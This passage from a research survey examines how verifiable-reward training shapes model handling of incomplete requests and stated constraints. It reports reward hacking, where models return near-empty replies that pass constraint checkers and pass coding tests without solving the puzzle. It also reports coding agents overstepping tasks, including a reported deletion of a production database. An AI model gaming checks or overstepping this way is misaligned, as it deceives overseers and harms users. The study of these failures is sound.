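or, rearranged, when q > (1 + p)/(1 + p + c). With p at 0.8 and a correct explanation, the threshold is 0.64, compared with 0.44 under Shi and colleagues' reward. If the model can't explain the gap, c is 0.3 and the threshold rises to 0.86. The reward therefore favours abstaining on a vague suspicion much less than abstaining for a reason the model can state.

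The table compares versions of the model on Liang and colleagues' own test. Figures are percentages.

| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Wrongly abstains | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains and names the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| SFT only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
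| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Same, with no penalty for wrongly abstaining | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, had much of the same effect as training. The original model could evidently find many of the gaps but rarely reported them unless it had seen examples of how to do so. Reinforcement learning without the SFT stage produced nearly as many abstentions, at 65.1%, but the model named the gap in only 8.5% of cases. Training with a verifier could teach this model when to abstain, but useful explanations depended heavily on demonstrations.

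Tong and colleagues went further and gave the highest reward for asking. In one of their problems, Olivia answered all ten questions in a contest and scored 29. In the original, a correct answer gains 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, so she got 7 right. The altered version leaves out both point values. A judge model sorts each reply into one of five categories, which determines the reward.

| Reply to the altered problem | Category | Reward |
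|---|---|---|
| She got 7 right | Silent hallucination | −1 |
| Assuming 5 points gained and 2 lost, she got 7 right | Explicit assumption | −0.3 |
| The problem doesn't give enough information | Abstention | 0.3 |
| With r points gained and w lost, she got (29 + 10w)/(r + w) right | Conditional answer | 0.6 |
| How many points does each answer gain or lose? | Question | 1 |

About 30% of the training problems had a missing premise. On the 274 test problems, this reward raised the average score to 51.7 for Qwen3-8B, 57.2 for Qwen3-14B and 53.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Training that rewarded only "I don't know" on problems with a missing premise gave scores of 48.7, 49.4 and 51.3, respectively. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% on GSM8K, compared with 93.9% after training on complete problems.

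These gains over plain abstention are modest, because a model that always abstained on the test problems would score 50. An average of 51.7 could even come from a model that asks about half the time and invents an answer otherwise. The researchers do report that abstention appeared early in training and that questions and conditional answers gradually replaced some of it. They also used the same five categories to train and test the models, so the scores partly measure how well the models learned the rubric.

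The order of the categories suits mathematics better than everyday requests. When someone wants a cover letter shortened, an assistant that assumes a one-page limit and says so may be more helpful than one that asks first, because the person already has a usable draft and can correct the assumption. Under this ordering, the reply that states its assumption would earn less than "I don't know".

### Rewards for covering several readings

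Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, studied requests whose wording allows several answers. In one example, a user asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, and the budget might apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. They trained Qwen3 4B Instruct to list up to five readings, each with its own answer, so the user can choose one.

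Their reward uses a different formula depending on whether the dataset lists several valid answers. For an ambiguous request it is recall,

R = (matched answers)/(valid answers)

and for a clear one it is precision,

R = (matched answers)/(answers given)

A program counts two database queries as a match if they return the same results. For ordinary questions, it gives partial credit according to how many words the two answers share. Returning only one reading of the film request earns 0.5, and returning both earns 1. If the request were clear, adding a second answer would lower the reward from 1 to 0.5. But on ambiguous requests, extra wrong readings don't lower the reward, provided the valid ones are among the five.

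The next table gives the share of ambiguous requests for which a model found every valid answer. The researchers trained on the first two datasets separately. They used the third, which has more complex databases, only to test the model trained on Ambrosia.

| Dataset | Prompt only | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA, questions about a passage | 45.5% | 20.3% | 61.0% |
| Ambrosia, database queries | 3.8% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
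| AmbiQT, database queries | 9.3% | 9.1% | 49.1% |

The SFT model did well on databases like those it was trained on but learned almost nothing that generalized. The reinforcement learning model found all the valid answers for nearly half of the requests in the new dataset, compared with 38.2% for a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

The model did not always learn to recognize clear requests. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of its answers were correct, about the same as before training, so most were unnecessary or wrong. Precision was much higher on clear database requests, at 74.7%. Saparina and Lapata argue that offering too many readings is safer than silently choosing one. That may be true for a risky database operation, but someone who asked a simple question would have to sort through the list every time.

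In their other experiments, sampling several separate responses did not recover the missing readings, which resembles the coding models that wrote the same program every time. Reasoning models did not reliably do better than ordinary assistants. On Ambrosia, the 235-billion-parameter reasoning version found every answer for 12.2% of ambiguous requests, and the ordinary assistant for 18.3%. On Abg-CoQA, the reasoning version did better, with 50.4% to the assistant's 45.5%. The researchers found that reasoning models often kept returning to one reading instead of considering others.

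This is the only one of these rewards that deals directly with what a person might have meant. It teaches a model to list plausible meanings, but it doesn't reward ranking them or using what is known about the person to choose one. A response that covered both a short and a long cover letter would earn full marks, even if the archivist's earlier messages made it obvious which one she needed.

### Complete answer keys as the source of the problem

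These experiments suggest that the failure to abstain comes mainly from answer keys that treat every question as complete, and little from verifiable rewards themselves. The strongest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who kept the models, the algorithm and the all-or-nothing scoring the same but replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP rose from 0.08 to 0.85. A simple program could still give the reward, since it only had to recognise "I don't know". Abstain-R1's fall to 4.4% without unanswerable questions also fits this explanation, but its SFT stage taught abstention too, so the RL data may not account for all of the difference.

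Complete answer keys affect some models more than others. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly in Tong and colleagues' experiment, and Tülu 3 lost only a point or two of recall. How much a model loses depends on how readily it abstained before this training, how long the training lasts and whether the prompts invite it to refuse. Earlier training stages can cause the same problem, as the fall at Tülu 3's SFT stage shows.

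Correcting the answer keys is harder outside mathematics. In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which questions were incomplete because someone had removed a fact. Saparina and Lapata relied on datasets that already listed several valid answers. Ordinary requests have no such labels, and whether an omission matters often depends on the person asking. A program can check a letter against a 300-word limit, but it can't tell from "Shorten this cover letter" whether the writer has a limit in mind.

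More helpful responses are harder for a simple program to judge. A text match can recognise "I don't know", but Liang and colleagues needed a verifier model to assess explanations, and Tong and colleagues needed a judge model to recognise useful questions. Like preference tuning, such rewards can favour whatever the judge happens to like. A simulated user who supplies the missing fact would avoid some of this, but none of these experiments included one. Every exchange ended with the model's first reply, and a question earned a reward only if someone had decided in advance that it should.

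## Experiments with verifiable rewards: stated constraints and tests

Suppose someone asks a model to explain relativistic speed and to end every sentence with an emoji. A short program can check the emoji constraint, but not whether the model fulfilled the request for an explanation. Unlike the problems on which RLVR made several models abstain less often, this prompt includes every fact the model needs. It only leaves unstated that the response should still explain relativistic speed.

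Experiments with stated constraints are relevant to underspecified requests only because they leave the demand for a useful answer unstated. They don't test whether a model can tell one person's purpose from another's, or whether it asks for clarification. Nearly every user wants a useful answer, so an empty one is unlikely to come from misjudging a particular user. More likely, training rewarded the model for passing a program's checks. A model that learns to satisfy those checks literally won't necessarily treat the user's requests just as literally, since the user may have given other instructions that no program checked.

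### Full marks for an empty answer

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which adds constraints to 300 real requests from chatbot users. Its 58 types of constraint include using a certain number of people's names and writing two statements for every question. A program scores only whether the reply meets the constraint.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, also had three judge models rate how well each reply answered the request, from 1 to 10. Among leading models, those that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantive explanation and scored 9.33. When the same request came with a constraint to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which received full credit from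 the program but 2.00 from the judges.

The judges rated each reply against the request without its constraint, so some loss of quality is unavoidable. An explanation in which every third word must be French will read badly even if a model writes it well. But a good explanation can easily contain five numbers, so the constraint doesn't explain the weakness of DeepSeek's reply. According to Yoon and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek V4 used reinforcement learning for instruction following, but that stage did not necessarily cause the weakness.

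### The part of the answer that the verifier doesn't score

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what such a reward omits. If x is the request, c the constraint and y a reply, then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every reply, so a good reply must both fit the constraint and be a likely answer to the request without the constraint. The verifier scores only the fit to the constraint.

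Suppose a model without the constraint would write a full explanation with emojis once in 1,000 replies and a single line containing only an emoji once in 100,000. Both satisfy the constraint, so the verifier gives each a reward of 1, but the formula makes the explanation 100 times as likely as the emoji alone.

Mroueh's analysis implies that training on this reward should favour empty replies over full ones only if the empty ones pass more reliably. Empty replies often will, because a short reply has fewer places to break a rule. For example, a model told not to repeat any word more than five times can pass most easily by writing very little.

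### Training on constraints

Yoon and colleagues compared three Olmo 3 DPO checkpoints with the RLVR checkpoints trained from them. In all three pairs, the RLVR checkpoint met more constraints but answered the requests less well. Given the request alone, the DPO checkpoint also assigned a lower probability to the RLVR checkpoint's replies than to its own.

These pairs can't show that the constraint rewards caused the decline, because the same stage also rewarded mathematics, code and chat. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant without DPO, which never overtook the version with DPO on their benchmarks, but those scores don't show whether preference tuning protects answer quality under constraints.

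Yoon and colleagues therefore ran RLVR on constraints alone. They used about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each, and rewarded each reply according to the share of constraints it met. They started from Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written-out reasoning, and from the Tülu 3 8B DPO checkpoint. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while answer quality fell in all five cases, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

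Part of this decline could again be unavoidable, because a model can write a better answer if it ignores a difficult constraint. When a reply went from failing the constraint to passing it, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both before and after training. The model had met those constraints with better answers before training, so the constraints themselves can't account for that loss.

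The decline was greatest for constraints on individual words, where the original models did worst, and the replies to those prompts became much shorter. This fits the prediction that training favours replies with fewer chances to fail. In one example, a user asked what a piece of code does and told the model not to repeat any word more than five times. The original model gave a clear three-sentence explanation, while the model after RLVR replied only "config". Both replies met the constraint.

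Pyatkin and colleagues found the same problem a year earlier, and their results suggest that the amount of constraint training matters. All the models in the table were trained from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint. IFEval and IFBench test checkable constraints, while AlpacaEval 2 scores responses by a judge model's preferences.

| Training after DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
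|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Official RLVR, mathematics and constraints | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Intensive RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| RLVR on constraints, with a preference reward added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The official recipe did not lower the score on AlpacaEval 2, but intensive training lowered it by more than a third. The benchmark doesn't add constraints to its requests, so the damage can spread to ordinary requests. One of the intensively trained models received a problem about the best price for potted flowers, along with requirements for a minimum length, certain keywords and highlighted text. It wrote the keywords over and over in bold and never mentioned the price.

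In the last row, a reward model trained on preferences also scored every reply that earned some verifier reward. Replies above a threshold gained a point and the others lost half a point. This restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score but lost much of the improvement on IFBench. Preference data thus added the unstated requirement that an answer be useful, at least as a judge model measures usefulness.

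Pyatkin and colleagues also used their verifiers to label pairs for DPO, preferring answers that met every constraint. From the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint, training on these pairs reached 79.7% on IFEval, while reinforcement learning on the same prompts reached 89.7%. Both methods used programs to check answers, so the extra gain came from reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report the quality of the DPO model's answers, so it is unclear whether DPO's weaker optimisation would have avoided the side effect.

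### Rewarding replies that still fit the request

Yoon and colleagues' correction, called CALIF, puts the omitted part of Bayes' rule back into the reward without using a judge. It measures how likely a reply is, given the request alone, by averaging the log-probability of its tokens under the model as it was before RLVR:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Before training, the original model writes one reply to the request with its constraint and another to the request without it. The average log-probabilities of these replies, both calculated from the request alone, serve as a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. If v is the verifier's reward, the new reward is

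r = v when ℓ is below ℓ₀

r = v + 0.1 when ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above 0

r = 0 when ℓ is above ℓ₁

The lower bound withholds the bonus from replies that fit the request less well than the original model's attempt. The upper bound guards against text that is merely easy to predict, such as a repeated phrase. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the method gives no bonus and applies only the upper bound.

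When asked about relativistic speed, the model trained on the verifier alone wrote one vague sentence and then remarked that every sentence ends with an emoji. That reply's average log-probability was −5.05, or a typical token probability of about 0.6%. The CALIF model's fuller explanation averaged −0.84, or about 43%. If the bounds were −1.25 and −0.70 and both replies passed the check, the vague reply would earn 1 and the explanation 1.1. With the same bounds, a repetitive reply averaging −0.3 would earn nothing.

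When all the sampled replies in a group pass, the bonus alone determines which of them become more likely, even if it is only 0.1. Bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

Across the five models, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, and quality ended at 4.59, slightly above its original level. The gain in constraint satisfaction was a little over two fifths of the gain from the verifier alone. The results for Qwen3-1.7B without written-out reasoning show why both bounds are necessary.

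| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RLVR | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Verifier plus a direct reward for likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

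Simply adding likelihood to the reward produced the worst answers. The model learned to write long, repetitive replies in which each token was easy to predict, exploiting this new part of the reward just as it had exploited the verifier. Strengthening the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model restored quality to 3.98, but at that setting constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

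CALIF depends on the original model answering requests well. A likely answer to "Shorten this cover letter" fits the original model's usual interpretation of the request, which may not be what the archivist needs. If that model tended to produce flattering replies, those would also fall well within the bounds. The correction preserves the way of filling gaps learned in earlier training stages but doesn't improve it.

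### Reasoning models that miss stated instructions

Reasoning models often fail to follow explicit instructions, which suggests that RLVR does not make models literal in general. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with added constraints such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. Of the 23 reasoning models they tested, the best met all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems.

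They also trained four Qwen2.5 models in different ways. SFT used 18,000 correct solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, and the models in the last column also received a reward of 0.1 for marking off the reasoning from the answer. Each figure is the percentage of problems on which the model met every constraint.

| Starting model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL from the start | RL from the start, with format reward |
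|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

Without the format reward, every kind of training lowered the score, while mathematical accuracy rose in nearly every case. Most of the drops are too small to support conclusions, since a percentage point is about four problems and the starting scores were low. The drop was clearest for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score halved after SFT on another model's long solutions and fell by about a third after reinforcement learning with the verifier from the start.

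The small format reward recovered most of the loss for Qwen2.5-7B but reduced its mathematical accuracy somewhat. The reward may have worked because the markers separate the answer from the reasoning. Released models without such markers generally followed constraints less well than others of similar size.

Longer reasoning seems to be part of the reason models miss stated constraints. Fu and colleagues gave a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, its score for following constraints rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the constraint score fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%.

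Another test repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then met every constraint on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but solved 63.8% of the problems, down from 70.0%. The model evidently could have followed many of the constraints it missed, but needed a reminder after a long stretch of mathematics.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, changed the prompt rather than the training, asking models to reason step by step before answering. Of 14 models, 13 then did worse on IFEval, with Llama 3 8B falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning sometimes helped with strict formats or unusual word requirements. More often, the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or broke one by adding a helpful but unrequested explanation or translation, which is nearly the opposite of literalism.

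This prompting effect is weak evidence about RLVR, because most of the models weren't reasoning models. Li and colleagues' few comparisons with reasoning-trained models show much smaller differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it, and DeepSeek V3 scored 85.2% compared with 83.3% for the reasoning model R1. The two DeepSeek models also differ in other parts of their training. Writing out reasoning can evidently distract a model that had little training in it, but the large reasoning models' scores drop only slightly.

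### Literal about what the program checks

The two sets of results conflict only if literalism is a single trait. In both, the models got better at what the program scored and worse at something it didn't score. Yoon and colleagues' program checked whether answers met the constraint but not whether they were useful, so constraint satisfaction improved and usefulness declined. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the program checked only the mathematical answer, so mathematics generally improved while compliance with constraints declined.

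The same split appears within a single set of models. Yoon and colleagues tested their five models on ComplexBench, which scores four kinds of requirement separately. RLVR on constraints raised the score for format, the category closest to the training constraints, in four of the five. It lowered the scores for word choice, meaning and usefulness in all five, even though some of the training constraints concerned keywords. For Tülu 3, format rose from 51.4 to 55.4 while usefulness fell from 58.9 to 50.0. The models had not become better at following instructions in general.

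Instructions about the reasoning itself also go unchecked in most cases, because verifiers usually score only the final answer. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open reasoning models instructions such as using a particular language or staying under a word limit. The models followed these instructions 57.3% of the time when they applied to the answer, but only 15.6% of the time when they applied to the reasoning. The study didn't compare training stages, so the models may have learned this behavior from SFT examples. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) suggests that developers can correct it directly by finding the first place where the reasoning breaks an instruction and training the model on a corrected version of that passage.

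One result seems to favour reinforcement learning over SFT. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models problems they had already solved, adding constraints that described features of their own solutions. A model could satisfy the constraints by repeating its earlier solution, yet many models now failed. GPT-4.1-mini solved only 50.8% of the programming problems it had solved before. In a preliminary comparison on mathematics, models trained by reinforcement learning again solved a larger share of their previously solved problems than models trained by SFT on long reasoning.

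But a model may also keep its accuracy by ignoring the constraints. Qi and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning that Fu and colleagues also tested. Its 32-billion-parameter version solved 67.6% of problems with constraints added, up from 65.5% without them, but met all the constraints on only 15.5%. A distilled model of the same size met them all on 42.6%, but its accuracy fell by almost 14 points. It is also uncertain how much of the lost accuracy is due to the constraints themselves. In the six models that Qi and colleagues checked, rewording problems to the same length without adding constraints accounted for between 20% and 70% of the loss.

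If models learn to satisfy only what the program checks, a broader check should help. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested this on puzzles in which a model has to state a general logical rule. When the verifier checked only that the rule gave the right results on the supplied cases, models learned shortcuts that passed the check without stating a general rule. Training with a stricter verifier, which also required the rule to work on an equivalent version of the puzzle, eliminated the shortcuts.

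Developers are also broadening their checks for ordinary instructions. *VerIF* (2025) uses a reasoning model to judge constraints that a program can't, and reports improvements on constraint types absent from training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has a separate reinforcement learning stage with two to six program-checked constraints per request, plus long conversations in which the model must remember earlier instructions. Training on these conversations is closer to the archivist's problem, because her 300-word limit also appears earlier in the conversation. But she never told the assistant to apply it, so the assistant would still have to work out that it mattered.

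### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Programming tests leave a similar gap because they check only some consequences of a correct solution, while the person wants the solution itself. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic game in which a model could pass the test without solving the puzzle. They measured how often models did this at successive checkpoints, using a separate calculation, kept out of the reward, to check whether the puzzle had been solved.

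The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval. A monitor model checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after SFT and RLVR for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after SFT and 17% after RLVR. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final rates were between 10% and 14%. The monitor's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human ones, so the large increases are more reliable than the exact percentages. The experiment started from released models, some of them already instruction-tuned, so the results don't show how a pure base model behaves.

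The SFT data used before RLVR could also affect whether a model hacked. Of eight models that went straight to RLVR on the game, only two learned to hack. The researchers then gave the other six SFT on about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every example that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed without solving the puzzle. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on more than 96% of the puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did. When the researchers removed that 1.2% before SFT and repeated the RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

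This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among replies a model can already produce. The demonstrations made the shortcut common enough for the model to sample it, and the reward then made it dominant. A developer who measured hacking only after SFT and before reinforcement learning would have found almost none and might have missed the problem.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried stating the missing requirement during RLVR by adding a line to the prompt that told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately. Hacking fell below 20%, but legitimate solutions also became less common, settling near 40% of puzzles with a mild wording and falling to zero with a stern one. Reducing the reward for hacked solutions worked better. The model kept improving at the puzzles, and the largest reduction also lowered its hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

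## What released models do and what their developers report

Most people use finished products such as ChatGPT and Claude rather than research checkpoints. Tests of released models show how these products handle incomplete requests, but not which training stage is responsible. The large developers don't publish full training recipes, and they may change the base model, data, rewards and surrounding software together between releases. Their prompting guides give some idea of what each company intended, but the companies also write them to advise customers on a product they sell.

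### Requirements left out on purpose

Yang and colleagues measured how often released models meet requirements that a prompt doesn't mention. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from prompts on the internet, a language model's list of possible failures, and mistakes in the output of smaller models. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important.

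Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. The selection rotated from prompt to prompt, so the researchers could compare how well a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. A short program or a judge model checked the outputs, and the judge agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

A model counted as guessing an omitted requirement if at least 98% of its outputs met that requirement. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini did so in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. A model can meet the summary requirement by always opening with one, but a useful weather warning depends on the trip. Much of the 41.1% may therefore not reflect any inference about what the developer wanted.

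The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of the omitted requirements, about a fifth more than Llama, so Llama guessed roughly 37%. Yang and colleagues suggest that o3-mini may have used its extra reasoning to infer requirements. But the two models come from different companies and differ in their base models, data and post-training, so RLVR is only one of many possible causes. If the overall figure is a simple average of the three models, GPT-4o guessed about 41%, only about three percentage points less than o3-mini. GPT-4o is from the same company as o3-mini and answers directly, but the two also differ in more than their reasoning training.

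Models also meet unstated requirements less consistently across updates than stated ones. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. When the prompt omitted a requirement, a model update lowered accuracy on it by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce skimmable text. An application that relied on skimmable output would have become worse after that update, even with the same prompt. Developers test whether a new model follows instructions, but they cannot test every default that customers depend on.

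Stating every requirement isn't a complete solution either, because accuracy on the listed requirements fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more of them. The smaller Llama model performed worst. A method that searches for the requirements worth stating and leaves out those the model already meets worked better, and its prompts were 43% shorter. The average gain from the researchers' methods was 4.8%.

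### Choices that models don't mention

A model that can detect a gap in a request may still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested this by giving ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time.

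The title overstates how well the models detected ambiguity, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. If a model flagged 70% of the 575 ambiguous questions and 60% of the 425 clear ones, and asked the user about each, nearly two in five of its queries would be unnecessary. A model that separates the two this poorly might serve people better by answering without asking. The models tested are also old by late 2026 standards, and the newest are from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation.

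Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made clarifying questions even rarer. The passages seem to have signaled that the question had an answer, even though they didn't show which meaning the user intended.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, provide stronger evidence from two newer Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna. The models turned questions into database queries. One question was about the average rental price per day of a group of films. A query can average the films' daily prices or divide their average price by their average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first calculation gives $2.00 and the second $1.50. Both queries run without error, so an analyst who sees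 only the number wouldn't know there was a choice.

Each of the 204 tests used three versions of a request. One left open which calculation to use, and the other two each specified one. The prompt told the model to state any assumption it made that the request didn't specify, and to provide queries for other interpretations. A program ran every query, and a judge model checked whether the explanation mentioned the choice of calculation.

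The models could usually do either calculation when the request specified it. But even in tests where a model got both specific versions right, it returned both calculations for the open version only 15–58% of the time, depending on the model. Across all tests, the models mentioned the choice in their explanations 38–70% of the time. They missed open choices even though the prompt included an instruction to report them. They almost never raised a choice that the wording had already settled, so they gave few false alarms, unlike the older models when judging ambiguity.

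Xu and colleagues reduced the problem without training a new model. Their system had a model decide whether a request left a choice open, then answered each interpretation in a separate call. The share of open requests for which it returned every interpretation was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than for a system that gives a single answer. The models evidently had much of the necessary ability but didn't use it reliably when writing a query.

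They also found that common benchmarks can penalise a reasonable answer. For 79 questions in the BIRD benchmark, two interpretations were valid but the answer key contained only one. Accepting both raised the four models' accuracy from 25% to 57%. If used as a training reward, such an answer key would have the same flaw as the mathematics problems that were all treated as complete, but the study doesn't show that anyone trained these four models this way.

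### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't necessarily make it more helpful. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested this with a simulated user who had a fixed set of preferences. If the model asked about a preference, the user revealed it. If the model answered and got a preference wrong, the user corrected it. If the model asked about something the user didn't care about, the user replied, "Please proceed with your best judgment".

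Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually answered on the first turn and then needed correction. The table gives GPT-5.4's results on ambiguous factual questions under three prompts. A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions. The score for irrelevant questions weights later ones more heavily.

| Measure | No instruction | Told to ask | Prompt refined on past mistakes |
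|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Turns per conversation | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions, weighted | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Clean conversations | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The instruction to ask reduced wrong assumptions by about two thirds but more than doubled the length of conversations, mostly with questions that the user had already answered or didn't care about. On chart requests, however, it raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%. To write the refined prompt, Dutta and colleagues had a coding assistant review 600 earlier conversations and add instructions to address recurring mistakes.

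Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each interpretation. A model that silently commits to one interpretation can therefore be right on the first turn in only one conversation per question, or about 31% of the total. Without instructions, GPT-5.4's share of clean conversations is close to that limit. In everyday use, some interpretations are much more common than others, so a good guess would succeed more often than in this test.

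### Agents that act on a guess

A wrong guess can do more harm when the model can act on it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a server. Each has a known safe action and 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one.

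The agents ran in isolated copies of these environments and didn't need permission for each command. A program compared each environment's state before and after the run and recorded an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. The table gives results for three models, all as percentages. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.

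| Harness and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Runs with an overstep | Oversteps among runs with an action | Runs that ended in a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |
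| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |

The agent overstepped in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The study's summary gives 55.8–67.8% because it counts only runs in which the agent acted.

Safety fell most when the target was unclear. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6% were safe when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Vague wording about the action itself lowered the figure less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. The agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, perhaps because they could see the possible targets and ask which one the user meant.

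Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, so the possible consequences hardly affected their behaviour. A person unsure which server to restart would probably check more carefully if customers were using it. The agents seem to have filled in incomplete instructions by guessing the most likely target, without accounting for the harm a wrong guess could do.

Even when the instruction named the target exactly, agents did more than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they took an action, so gaps in the instruction don't explain every overstep. The agents worked with their usual safeguards off, so these rates don't predict how often accidents would happen in a company where people approve risky commands.

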